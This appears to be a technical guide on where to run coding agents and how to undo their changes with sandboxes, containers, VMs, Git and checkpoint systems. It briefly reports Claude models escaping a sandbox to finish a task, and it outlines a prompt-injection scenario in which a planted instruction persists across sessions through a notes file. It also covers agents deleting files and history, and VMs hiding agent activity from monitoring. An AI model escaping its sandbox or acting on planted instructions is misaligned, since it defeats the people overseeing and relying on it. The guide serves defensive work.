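Automatic checks and developers reading prompts both let some harmful actions through, so the damage depends on what the agent can reach. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox isn't enough for unattended work because it covers only shell commands. Anyone who bypasses approval prompts should run the whole harness inside an isolation boundary. With auto mode, Anthropic considers such a boundary useful extra protection but doesn't require it.

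### Five places to run an agent

The team of 20 could run its agents in a sandboxed process on each laptop, in a development container, in a container with gVisor, in a virtual machine or on a vendor's servers. gVisor handles a container's system calls itself instead of passing them straight to the kernel. The table compares these five options. Its first two start-up times come from Wang and Zheng's tests, and its information on gVisor and Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine, comes from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*. The host is the machine the agent's environment runs on.

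| Place | Shared with the host | What the team has to mount | Start-up and running cost | What a kernel flaw would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed process | Kernel, user account, most files for reading | Nothing | About 30 ms per command with bubblewrap | The whole laptop |
| Development container | Kernel, mounted directories | The repository, and usually a volume for the harness's login and settings | A few hundred milliseconds to start, little afterwards | On Linux, the whole laptop |
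| Container with gVisor | Mounted directories, and the kernel only through gVisor | The same as for any container | Almost nothing for pure computation, about 2 times slower for simple system calls, up to 10 to 200 times slower for opening and closing many files | Little, unless gVisor has a flaw too |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, mounted directories | The repository, or nothing if the agent has its own copy | Firecracker boots in under 125 ms and adds less than 5 MiB of memory; most others need more | The contents of the virtual machine |
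| Vendor's cloud | Nothing on the laptop | Nothing, since the session clones the repository | No load on the laptop; Claude Code sessions get about 4 virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk | The vendor's virtual machine and whatever the team sent there |

Start-up time rarely matters much. Bubblewrap starts once per command, but this adds only about six seconds to a session of 200 commands, and a container usually starts only once per session.

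gVisor's running cost could matter more for the dependency upgrade, because installing JavaScript packages means opening and closing thousands of small files. If that takes ten seconds on the laptop, a tenfold slowdown makes it 100 seconds and a 200-fold slowdown more than half an hour. The team should time one real installation before choosing gVisor.

Firecracker's figures don't apply to every small virtual machine. Docker uses its own virtual machine software for Docker Sandboxes, and a post on its blog says they start in seconds. Disk space is a bigger drawback than startup time. Each sandbox has a 20 GB main disk and a separate 10 GB disk for Docker's data by default, according to Docker's *Troubleshooting*. Sandboxes don't share images, so a developer with three of them could fill 90 GB.

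### What a kernel flaw changes

In an ordinary container, a program's system calls go directly to the host's kernel, and a single flaw in that kernel may be enough to let the program escape. On macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so a kernel flaw would first expose that machine and the folders it shares with the laptop. Hostile code running under gVisor would have to get past gVisor first, and even then would have only limited access to the host's kernel. A flaw in a virtual machine's own kernel doesn't directly endanger the host.

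Anthropic's guides differ slightly on which option is safest. One says a dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation. The other rates gVisor and virtual machines equally when a team sets them up correctly, because a virtual machine is only as secure as its hypervisor and the code that emulates its hardware. For a team of 20, the choice between gVisor and a virtual machine probably matters less than what the team mounts inside it.

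Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. The team should therefore install updates to the kernel, container software and hypervisor promptly, and keep the production password off both the host and the container.

Most damage doesn't require a kernel flaw, because local sandboxes, containers and virtual machines all let the agent use whatever files and connections the team has allowed. Isolation also doesn't stop the harness from sending the model's provider prompts and the files the agent reads.

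### The whole harness in a local sandbox

Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta package, extends the kernel-enforced limits of Claude Code's shell sandbox to the entire harness, including its file tools, hooks and MCP servers. It doesn't need Docker. The developer lists the permitted directories and domains in a settings file and starts the harness with `srt claude`.

Claude Code has to write to its own configuration directory, `~/.claude`. Anthropic points out that a sandboxed agent could use this access to save a hook or permission rule that takes effect the next time somebody starts Claude Code outside the sandbox. The developer should block writes to the files that hold such settings.

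If the settings file is missing, the runtime still starts, with no network access and almost nothing writable, so a successful start doesn't prove that it loaded the team's rules. If the file is invalid, the runtime refuses to start. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files once, at launch, so it doesn't protect the Git hooks of a repository that the agent clones later. The developer should therefore review whatever the session created.

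### Development containers

A development container holds a project's tools, and an editor such as VS Code connects to it from outside. The terminal, the build and the agent run in the container. The repository stays on the laptop and Docker mounts it in the container, so the agent's edits appear immediately in the developer's copy.

As long as nobody has mounted the home directory, the new library's set-up script would not find the laptop's `~/.bashrc` or the forgotten production password during the upgrade. It could still change a build script in the repository, which the developer might later run on the laptop.

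Anthropic's *Development containers* describes an example container whose firewall blocks all destinations except those on a list. The firewall filters connections directly instead of relying on programs to use a proxy, so the team's database driver, which ignores proxies, should reach the test database once the team adds the database's address to the list. The container needs `NET_ADMIN` and `NET_RAW` to run the firewall. These are two of the capabilities into which Linux divides an administrator's powers, and a team that filters traffic outside the container can leave both out.

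The harness's own login is also inside the container, where a malicious project could steal it, so Anthropic advises using development containers only with trusted repositories. OpenAI gives the same advice for running Codex in a development container with Codex's own sandbox switched off.

For a job that only analyses code, the team can use a much tighter container. This command adapts an example in Anthropic's deployment guide to the team's workspace:

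```bash
docker run \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /home/agent:size=500m \
  --tmpfs /tmp:size=100m \
  --network none \
  --pids-limit 100 --memory 2g \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  -v ~/app:/workspace:ro \
  -v ~/agent-proxy.sock:/run/proxy.sock:ro \
  agent-image
```

- `--cap-drop ALL` removes every capability, including the two that the firewall needs.
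- `no-new-privileges` stops a process from gaining rights by starting a more privileged program.
- `--read-only` makes the container's own file system unwritable, and the `--tmpfs` lines add two writable directories in memory, which disappear when the container stops.
- `--network none` cuts the container off from outside networks. The socket in the last `-v` line leads to a proxy on the host, through which the harness can reach the model.
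- `--memory` and `--pids-limit` cap memory and the number of processes, so a runaway test can't freeze the laptop.
- `--user 1000:1000` runs the agent as an ordinary user.
- `:ro` after `/workspace` lets the agent read the code but not change it. The upgrade would need this mount to be writable.

The agent can still read a `.env` file through a read-only mount, so the team should leave that file out of the mounted copy.

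A container is harder to use as a sandbox when the project itself needs Docker, perhaps to start a test database. Mounting the host's Docker socket gives the agent far too much access, and Docker's *Architecture* recommends doing so only for trusted tools. Running a second Docker inside the container commonly requires privileged mode, which removes much of the container's isolation. Docker Sandboxes avoid both problems by giving each virtual machine its own Docker service, so the agent can start and delete containers without touching the developer's.

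### A sandbox inside a container

The container protects the laptop from the agent. A kernel sandbox inside it can also protect the harness's login and settings from the agent's shell commands.

The inner sandbox works if the container allows bubblewrap to create namespaces. OpenAI's example container for Codex includes bubblewrap for this purpose. Many containers block the operations that bubblewrap needs, and the harnesses respond differently:

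- In a container without special privileges, Claude Code's sandboxed commands fail with the error "Can't mount proc on /newroot/proc". `/proc` is the directory through which Linux shows information about running processes, and bubblewrap can't create a private version of it there.
- Codex's sandbox may not work either. In that case, OpenAI advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and starting Codex with `--sandbox danger-full-access`, so that it doesn't attempt a second layer.
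- Cursor tests at start-up whether its sandbox can run and leaves the option out of the menu if it can't, according to a reply in the forum thread *Sandbox mode unavailable in Dev Container unless disabling security options*.

When Claude Code's sandbox runs inside a container, the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting makes it reuse the container's existing `/proc`. Sandboxed commands can then see information about other processes that a private `/proc` would hide. Anthropic says the setting considerably weakens the sandbox and should be used only where the outer container already isolates the agent well enough.

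The title of the Cursor thread suggests that a developer can also start the inner sandbox by switching off some of the container's security options. This is usually a bad trade, because it weakens the boundary that protects the laptop to protect a few files inside the container. If the inner sandbox needs extra privileges, the team should make the container the only boundary, give the harness a login that the team can quickly revoke, and open only trusted repositories in the container.

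### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic isolates its own products differently depending on where the code runs and who is supervising it. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. This doesn't expose the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own systems and keep customers apart. The drawback is that Claude can't access the user's files, and its file system lasts for only one session.

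Claude Code runs on the developer's machine because it needs the files and tools there. Anthropic assumed its users could read a shell command and judge the risk. The harness stays outside the sandbox and can grant exceptions, so a planted instruction or a careless approval can lead to an unsafe exception.

Many Claude Cowork users wouldn't understand a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every `.tmp` file in the current folder and its subfolders. Asking them to approve exceptions would achieve little, so Anthropic put the agent in a virtual machine that had access only to the chosen workspace and a `.claude` folder. At first, the agent loop, which sends requests to the model and runs its tool calls, also ran inside the virtual machine. No program on the host had the authority to grant an exception.

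This design was secure, but whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't explain the error. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now help the user fix the virtual machine when it crashes. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections are available to any code Claude runs.

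Anthropic also took local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, where they were hard to audit and broke when the machine updated. Some had to run on the host anyway, because they work with local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. This second move deserves more caution, because Cowork's virtual machine wouldn't restrict a server with access to the production database.

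### Mount modes

A virtual machine offers little protection to a directory that the team mounts with full write access. Cowork has three mount modes:

| Mode | What the agent can do | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files | Summarising a folder of contracts |
| Read-write without deletion | Read, create and change files, but not delete them | Adding reports to a shared folder |
| Read-write | Read, create, change and delete files | Reorganising a folder that has a backup |

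The middle mode would stop an agent from deleting the only copy of a file during cleanup. It presumably wouldn't stop the agent from overwriting that file, so it doesn't replace a backup. Software that enforces any of these modes has to follow symbolic links (entries that point to another path) before checking whether a path is permitted. Otherwise, a link in the workspace could give the agent access to files outside it.

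Docker Sandboxes offer a choice between no mount, a direct mount and a clone. With a direct mount, the agent edits the developer's real files, and Docker says that no boundary separates those edits from the host. In clone mode, the virtual machine gets the repository read-only, and the agent works on a private copy. None of the agent's changes reach the laptop until somebody fetches them, so build scripts and Git hooks it has changed can't run there before then.

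Developers can easily end up in the wrong mode, because `sbx run claude` mounts the current directory directly unless they add `--clone` to get a private copy. The mode of an existing sandbox is fixed, so switching means copying out any work, deleting the sandbox and creating a new one. Git can also be noticeably slow with a direct mount of a large repository.

Teams that build their own containers can use an overlay file system as a middle option. The agent appears to edit the project, but its changes go to a separate layer, which a developer can inspect and then apply or discard.

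### What monitoring software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops to watch programs and files for signs of an attack and alert the security team. When Anthropic introduced Cowork, customers' security teams asked why their EDR software couldn't monitor activity inside it.

The virtual machine isolates Claude from the host, but it also prevents the host's EDR software from inspecting the programs and files inside. The software detects only a single hypervisor process. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If an agent in the virtual machine began reading every file in the workspace, the security team might not find out until somebody checked the logs.

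Containers on a Linux laptop have less of this problem because their processes run on the host's kernel and appear in its process list. Sharing the kernel makes monitoring easier, though it also makes escape easier. The team should get agreement from whoever runs its monitoring before moving agents into virtual machines, because the move could silence alerts that somebody relies on.

### Sandboxes on a shared cluster

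The team could run its agents on a cluster, a group of servers that share work, instead of on laptops. Kubernetes, the most common program for managing clusters, runs containers in units called pods. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out a design for running agents this way, on the assumption that an attacker has taken full control of them. The design is untested, so it is more useful as a checklist of measures than as evidence that they work.

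Each session gets a new sandbox, and Kubernetes deletes it afterwards. These lines come from Podala Narasimha's longer configuration:

```yaml
runtimeClassName: gvisor
automountServiceAccountToken: false
containers:
  - name: runtime
    resources:
      limits: {cpu: "1", memory: 1Gi, ephemeral-storage: 512Mi}
```

- `runtimeClassName: gvisor` runs the pod with gVisor. The alternative is Kata Containers, which gives each pod a small virtual machine with its own kernel.
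- `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the service token out of the pod. Kubernetes normally puts this token in every pod, and programs there can use it to send commands to the cluster. If the token's account has broad rights, an agent that finds it could change other people's workloads.
- `limits` caps the processor time, memory and disk space, so one agent stuck in a loop can't starve the other 19 developers' sessions.

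These limits suit short scripts. For a whole agent, Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* recommended one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk in October 2025. Twenty agents running at once would need 20 processors, 20 GiB of memory and 100 GiB of disk, and the project's own tests may well need more.

New sandboxes are practical only if developers don't have to wait for them. The open-source Agent Sandbox project, part of Kubernetes, keeps a pool of sandboxes ready. Podala Narasimha reports that Google's Kubernetes service has a managed version that uses gVisor and supplies a sandbox in less than a second. Microsoft's Kubernetes service offers Kata. Amazon's had no managed equivalent as of October 2026, so teams using it had to install gVisor or Kata and keep it patched.

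### What one session leaves for the next

It is tempting to save time by keeping one container running for everybody. Suppose two developers use the same container one after the other:

1. The first developer's agent upgrades the database library and reads its documentation, which contains a planted instruction.

2. The agent copies the instruction into a notes file that the harness loads at the start of every session. It also leaves a copy of some test credentials in the temporary directory.

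3. The first developer finishes, and the container keeps running.

4. The second developer starts an unrelated task. The harness loads the notes file, and the new agent may follow the planted instruction with the second developer's access. It can also read the leftover credentials.

The second developer never opened the documentation, so nothing in their session would explain the agent's behaviour. Anthropic expects this kind of persistence to become a bigger problem as agents keep more memory between sessions. Deleting the container after each session removes both the file and the instruction, unless they are in a directory that is kept after the container is deleted.

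Rebuilding a development container erases the harness's login, so developers often keep `~/.claude` in a persistent volume. If the volume has a fixed name, such as `claude-code-config`, every project on the machine shares its settings and session history. Adding `${devcontainerId}` to the name gives each project its own volume.

Docker Sandboxes keep installed packages and the agent's history after the agent stops, until somebody deletes the sandbox. Docker also mounts one shared store of agent skills (reusable instructions) in all sandboxes for supported agents. The mount is read-only by default, and a team should keep it that way so that one agent can't plant instructions there for the others.

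Claude Code's cloud sessions save time more safely. Anthropic runs the team's set-up script before Claude starts, saves a snapshot of the disk and begins later sessions from it. Those sessions include packages that the script installed, but not ones that the agent added mid-session. The snapshot lasts about seven days, so if the script installs a compromised package, every session in that environment could start with it until Anthropic rebuilds the snapshot, which the team can force by changing the script.

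### Working in a vendor's cloud

Each Claude Code cloud session gets a new virtual machine with a fresh clone of the repository. The machine doesn't contain the forgotten production password on a developer's laptop or the developer's other projects. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, is already installed, so the agent can test the upgrade on a disposable database without contacting the team's own.

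The clone comes from GitHub, so the agent doesn't get commits that the developer hasn't pushed. A developer can also upload a local repository. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, a full upload includes uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks and the history of all branches. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files that look like credentials, such as `.env`. A password that somebody committed and later deleted is still uploaded, because it remains in the history.

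Anyone who uses a shared cloud environment can read its ordinary environment variables and set-up script, so a password in either place is available to the whole team and its agents.

The main disadvantage is that the session can't use programs or personal settings that exist only on the laptop. It also doesn't support company logins that need a browser, and it may stop a build that needs much more than 16 GB of memory.

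### Matching the place to the work

In the dependency upgrade, trusting the repository isn't enough, because the team wrote the repository but strangers wrote the library and its set-up script. For a well-known library, a development container is a reasonable choice. For an obscure one, the team should use a virtual machine with a private clone, or a cloud session. Neither the virtual machine nor the cloud session should contain any important credentials.

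| Trust in the code | Can the user judge commands? | Need for local tools | Where to run the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own code and well-known libraries | Yes | Needs programs or devices on the laptop | Sandboxed process, with the developer watching |
| The team's own code and well-known libraries | Yes | Build tools and a test database are enough | Development container with a firewall, including for unattended work |
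| The team's own code and well-known libraries | Yes | Needs to start containers | Virtual machine with its own Docker service |
| The team's own code and well-known libraries | No | Needs a few local files | Virtual machine with one narrow mount, read-only if possible |
| Unfamiliar repository or obscure library | Yes | The team can install the tools inside | Virtual machine with a private clone |
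| Unfamiliar repository or obscure library | No | None | Vendor's cloud, with a short list of permitted domains |
| Code from many users on shared servers | Nobody reviews each command | None | gVisor or Kata, with a new sandbox for every session |

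## Isolating and undoing changes with version control

Agents need to edit the source code wherever they run, and some of their edits will be wrong. Git can easily reverse most of these, but only if it already holds a copy of the earlier content. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether people could recover, 31% of cases were easy to fix, for instance with one Git command, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. People seldom report mistakes they fixed quickly, so permanent loss is probably rarer than that in everyday work.

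### What Git records

A commit saves the state of every tracked file, together with the identifier of the commit before it. `git add` copies a file's current content into the index, also called the staging area, and `git commit` saves whatever the index contains. A file in the workspace can therefore differ from both its staged and last committed versions, and Git has no copy of the newest edits until somebody stages them.

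| State of the file | What Git holds | If an agent overwrites the file |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Every committed version | The developer can restore any of them |
| Staged but not committed | The staged version | The developer can restore that version |
| Tracked, with newer edits that nobody staged | The last staged or committed version | The newer edits are lost |
| Untracked (new, never added) | Nothing | The content is lost |
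| Ignored | Nothing | The content is lost, and `git status` doesn't show that the file changed |

Git also keeps a log of past branch positions, called the reflog. Whenever a branch moves to a different commit, Git records its previous position, so a developer can find a commit that no branch contains any more. By default, Git keeps these entries for at least 30 days. The log exists only in the local copy of the repository and covers only commits.

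All of this is in the `.git` directory at the top of the workspace. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite this directory like any other. Doing so destroys the reflog along with the commits.

### Preparing the repository

A few minutes of preparation decide how much the developer can recover later. For the dependency upgrade, the steps are:

1. Start from a clean state. `git status --short --ignored` lists changed, untracked and ignored files. The developer commits anything worth keeping and copies ignored files such as `.env` to a place the agent can't write to.

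2. Save a copy of the history that the agent can't change. `git bundle create ~/app-before-upgrade.bundle --all` writes all branches and their commits to one file. The file has to be outside the agent's writable directories. A copy on the hosting service also works if the agent has no credential for changing it.

3. Give the agent its own branch and worktree, with `git worktree add -b upgrade-db ../app-upgrade`.

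4. Commit after each step that works. If the new library version, the changed database calls and the repaired tests are in separate commits, the developer can reverse one and keep the others.

5. Review the difference before each commit. Plain `git diff` leaves out staged changes and the content of new files. Soldani therefore advises opening new files and then reading `git diff --staged`, which shows exactly what the next commit will contain.

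6. Push by hand. Soldani treats the push as a separate step that a person owns, and warns against scripts that commit and push at the end of every session, because they can publish secrets or half-finished work.

The second step saves only commits, so it's no substitute for the first.

### What a worktree separates

A worktree is a second working directory attached to the same repository, with its own files, branch and index. The agent's edits in `app-upgrade` don't change the developer's files in `app`, and agents in separate worktrees don't accidentally overwrite each other's work. A new worktree contains only committed files, so it starts without the developer's untracked notes or the ignored `.env`. If the tests need settings, the developer can supply a file with only test credentials.

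A worktree does not restrict processes, however. An agent in `app-upgrade` can still open `../app/.env` unless a sandbox prevents it. The worktrees also share one history, one set of Git hooks and one list of stashed changes, so an agent in one worktree can delete a branch that somebody else needs. If both agents use the same test database, one can break the other's tests by changing the database's structure. Each worktree therefore needs a sandbox, as the main workspace does.

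A private clone provides more isolation because it has its own `.git` directory. When the clone and the original are on the same disk, Git normally saves space by sharing the stored files for old commits between them, so damage to those files could affect both. `git clone --no-hardlinks` makes a full copy instead.

Separate directories only postpone conflicts until somebody combines the work. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several agents on one project, gives each agent a shadow workspace. Copying an agent's files back would overwrite any changes other agents had made to them in the meantime, so the system compares three versions of each file: the one the agent started from, the one now in the project, and the agent's own. If the project's version hasn't changed since the agent started, the agent's version can replace it safely.

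Git makes the same three-way comparison when it merges branches, but comparing text doesn't catch every conflict. If one agent renames a function at the top of a file and another adds a call to the old name further down, the edits merge cleanly and the program breaks. *Aegis OS* can run a check, such as a compiler, on the combined files before they reach the project. Teams that use ordinary branches should likewise rerun their tests after every merge.

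### How agents damage the history

Several Git commands delete work, and an agent can easily run one while tidying up or trying to get past an error.

| Action | What disappears | Where a copy may remain |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` or `git restore .` | Uncommitted edits to tracked files | Git's storage, for edits that somebody had staged |
| `git clean -fd` | Untracked files, and ignored ones too if the command includes `-x` | Nowhere in Git |
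| `git commit --amend` or `git rebase` | The original commits, which Git replaces with new ones | The local reflog |
| `git push --force` | Commits on the hosting service that the new history leaves out | The copy of anyone who had fetched them |
| `git push origin --delete feature-x` | The shared branch | The copy of anyone who had fetched it |
| Deleting `.git` | All local history, including the reflog | The hosting service or the bundle |

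Discarding uncommitted work is the worst of these for a single developer, since Git usually has nothing to restore.

When an agent amends an old commit, Git must also replace every commit that came after it, because each commit includes its parent's identifier and amending changes that identifier. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) notes that if a million later commits led back to the amended one, all of them would be replaced. The new commits may have nearly identical content, but colleagues who had built on the old ones now have branches that diverge from the shared one.

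On the laptop, recovery usually takes two commands. `git reflog` lists the earlier positions, and `git branch rescue` followed by the identifier of the lost commit creates a branch at that commit. If a branch was deleted on the hosting service, a colleague who had fetched it can push it back with `git push origin origin/feature-x:refs/heads/feature-x`. The colleague shouldn't run `git fetch --prune` first, because that removes the local record of branches that no longer exist on the service.

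Cleaning up can destroy these last copies. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test task built around this danger. Several unmerged branches have been deleted, so their work survives only as commits that no branch contains. The agent has to recover that work and also remove every trace of leaked passwords from the history, which ends with purging all commits that nothing refers to. Both parts of the job are legitimate, but an agent that purges those commits before putting the lost work back on a branch destroys it permanently.

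### Making the Git directory read-only

Codex makes the `.git` directory read-only by default, which stops sandboxed commands from amending commits, deleting local branches or erasing the reflog. This does not protect uncommitted work, because the agent can still overwrite the working files. It also does not protect branches on the hosting service, whose safety depends on the agent's credentials and network access.

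Requiring approval for every commit discourages the small commits that make recovery easy. If each of the 20 developers ran two sessions a day with eight commits each, the team would get 320 extra prompts a day. An approved commit also runs outside the sandbox, as do any project scripts that Git starts at that point, so the developer should check whether the agent has edited those scripts.

Developers can avoid the prompts by committing from their own terminal after reading the changes, which suits a session with a few large steps. For longer sessions, a private clone is probably better. The agent commits freely there but can't reach the developer's own repository, and the developer fetches the finished branch. If the agent ruins the clone's history, the team loses only the work since the last fetch. This works with Claude Code's default rules, or with Codex in a container that provides the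 isolation instead.

### Checkpoints and shadow repositories

Somebody has to make a commit at the right moment, whereas a checkpoint is a saved state that the harness creates automatically. Claude Code creates one for every prompt the developer sends, and the `/rewind` command can restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

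Other harnesses use a shadow repository, a second Git repository that records the same files separately from the project's own history. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) explains that OpenDev, an open-source agent, takes a snapshot at each step that changes files. OpenDev copies the project's ignore rules, so its shadow repository lacks the ignored `.env` as well. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, covers only the working directory and deletes its shadow repository when the session ends, so a developer who discovers the damage the next morning would have no checkpoint to restore.

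*Tracybot* (2026), a tool that traces generated code back to the prompt behind it, stores snapshots in the project's repository but outside every branch. Some snapshots contain discarded experiments or files that nobody should share, so the tool filters them before sharing any. Snapshots in general need this filtering because they can preserve a password that the developer thought was gone.

Checkpoints also differ from commits in purpose. A commit has a message, colleagues can review it, and it lasts as long as the history. A checkpoint is private, usually kept on one machine, and meant for quick recovery. The developer needs both, because the harness may have saved a state that nobody thought to commit.

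### Gaps in Claude Code's checkpoints

Claude Code's checkpoints record what its file-editing tools change, which leaves several documented gaps. These applied as of November 2026:

- **Files that only shell commands changed.** If the agent runs a script that rewrites 50 files, a rewind leaves them rewritten. According to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, there is an exception for a file that an editing tool had already modified in the main conversation.
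- **Most edits by subagents.** A subagent is a further agent that the main one starts for part of the task. Rewinding restores its edits only in one case, when it runs as a particular kind of skill in the foreground.
- **Edits from outside the session.** Claude Code normally doesn't capture the developer's manual edits or those of another session, unless they affect files that the current session has also changed.
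- **Linked files.** A rewind skips symbolic links and hard links, and shows how many files it skipped. The package manager pnpm creates hard links, so a project's installed libraries can fall into this group.
- **Everything outside the files.** A rewind doesn't reverse database changes, pushed commits or sent messages.

Rewinding also deletes files that Claude created after the checkpoint. If the developer has added notes to one of them, those notes could disappear, so it's safer to commit or copy the current state first.

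The first gap matters most for the dependency upgrade, because installing a library and converting old code both involve shell commands. Developers can check for it beforehand by having the agent change a disposable file with a shell command and then rewinding.

### Restoring the files and the conversation together

Zhuang and colleagues' system, AgentRewind, lets the agent itself decide when to return to an earlier state. It saves the conversation so far and the workspace files as a checkpoint at every decision the model makes. When the agent concludes that it's stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and the conversation, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

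In one test, an agent ran a catalogue generator with the wrong setting, and the generator overwrote six deliberately damaged test files with valid ones. Without AgentRewind, the agent tried to recreate the originals but couldn't reproduce their exact contents. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to the moment before the generator ran, kept its earlier repairs to the library and chose the right setting.

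Across 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Starting over with notes from the failed attempts reached 78.0%, so a second try with better information accounts for much of the improvement. After each submission, the test system also reported to the agent which requirement it had failed, and few real projects have such reliable feedback.

When the researchers restored the conversation but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the result without any rewinding. The agent no longer had a record of the changes it had made, which were still on the disk. The "Restore conversation" option in Claude Code's rewind menu has the same effect, so a developer who wants to undo a mistake should normally restore the code as well.

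AgentRewind restores only the workspace. It leaves `.env`, other secrets and the contents of `.git` as they are, and it can't reverse network requests or changes to outside services. The results show that rewinding helps agents finish their tasks, but not that it prevents harm.

### Holding changes back until somebody accepts them

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, puts the agent's changes in a separate store and leaves the real files untouched until the developer accepts them. It works like this:

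1. The agent's command runs with a view of the whole disk in which every write, deletion and renaming goes to the store.

2. After the command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed.

3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way.

4. At the end, the developer reads the remaining changes and applies or discards them. The agent can do neither.

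If an agent has read a secret, discarding its changes can't undo that. YoloFS therefore prompts the developer before a command reads from a sensitive location such as the home directory.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3 it accepted the changes, but the real files were still intact and the developer could have rejected the changes. One of those 3 closely resembles the team's upgrade. A library's set-up script overwrote `config.json` and `.env` with production settings, and Claude judged the result "safe and expected for a dependency installation", so a list of changed files helps an agent only if it recognises which change is harmful.

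YoloFS succeeded in 99% of 112 routine tasks and needed an average of 0.4 responses from the user, compared with 98% and 0.9 for Claude Code alone. It barely slowed reading and writing, and it applied more than 100,000 changed files in 3.5 seconds. But the projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A real installation can change thousands of files, and both the agent and the developer would find it much harder to spot two bad ones. YoloFS also needs its own addition to the Linux kernel and supports only two kernel versions.

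*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, December 2025) describes a simpler system that automatically decides whether to undo a command's changes. It treats each command as a transaction, so either all of the command's changes take effect or none do. The system blocks commands on a list of dangerous ones and lets harmless ones run. Before any other command, it copies the project. If the command reports failure, the system restores the copy, and if the command reports success, it deletes the copy.

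The system blocked all 20 dangerous commands and restored the project after all 20 failures. Its weakness is that it detects failure by the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. A script that deletes the source code as intended reports success, so the system would keep the damage and discard the saved copy. It is therefore better suited to cleaning up after a half-finished installation than to catching an overeager action.

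Copying a 250 MB project raised the time for one installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these times imply about 39%. Either would be acceptable for an installation, but the delay would grow with the size of the project.

### State outside the repository

Databases and running services can matter as much as the files in a repository. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) designed a repair task that depended on a database outside the repository, stopped the work partway through, and had a new agent continue. The new agent failed all five attempts when only the code changes were restored from Git, but succeeded in four of five when the whole machine was restored from a snapshot.

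Graviet works for Daytona, which sells such sandboxes, and one specially built task doesn't show how often the difference matters. On five other tasks in the same paper, fresh attempts succeeded 17 times out of 25 and attempts continued from snapshots only 6 times, partly because a snapshot keeps an agent's bad edits along with its good ones.

A snapshot of the machine still leaves out a database on another server. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, deal with this through compensating actions, which are further operations that cancel earlier ones. Suppose the agent changes 200 rows in a table. Planarian passes the request through a proxy, which runs three statements as one database transaction:

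1. It saves the old values of the rows.

2. It makes the change.

3. It records which rows the change affected.

To roll back, Planarian writes the old values back, then restores the local files and running programs to the same moment. It undoes the most recent request first. If one request raised a price from 10 to 20 and the next raised it to 30, undoing them in the original order would leave the price at 20 instead of 10.

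Planarian added 3% to the running time of 50 database tasks, and it rejects any request that it can't undo. The prototype handles only SQL databases, and only requests that go through its proxy. It also depends on nobody else changing the same data. In a test database that 20 developers share, writing back the old values could erase a colleague's newer ones. Giving each agent a disposable database would avoid this problem.

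Some effects, such as a sent email or a leaked password, have no compensating action. Restoring a checkpoint can even lead an agent to repeat such an effect. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, describe an agent that buys a laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval and authorises payment to one supplier, then returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may request approval again or order from the second supplier too.

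Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record of past authorisations that the agent can't edit and that a restore doesn't erase. Without such a record, a developer who rewinds a session should tell the agent what it has already sent, published or paid for.

### Recovering from one bad session

Suppose the developer skipped most of the preparation and ran the upgrade in the main workspace with Claude Code. All tracked files matched the last commit, but the directory also contained three untracked drafts of documentation. The developer had allowed the agent to push this branch. The session went wrong as follows:

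- Claude changed 9 tracked files and 2 of the drafts with its editing tools.
- A conversion script that Claude ran changed another 5 tracked files and the third draft.
- The library's set-up script overwrote `.env`, which Git ignores.
- A test overwrote 200 rows in one table of the shared test database.
- Claude committed the 14 tracked files and pushed the commit.

That makes 19 damaged items: 14 tracked files, 3 untracked files, 1 ignored file and 1 database table. The comparison table shows how many of them each method would restore. For the research systems, we assume they had been running from the start. For Planarian, we assume the test had used its proxy and nobody else had changed the rows.

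| Method | Tracked files (14) | Untracked files (3) | Ignored file (1) | Database table (1) | Pushed commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git revert`, then a push | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A new commit cancels it, but it stays in the history |
| Claude Code's `/rewind` | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| AgentRewind | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
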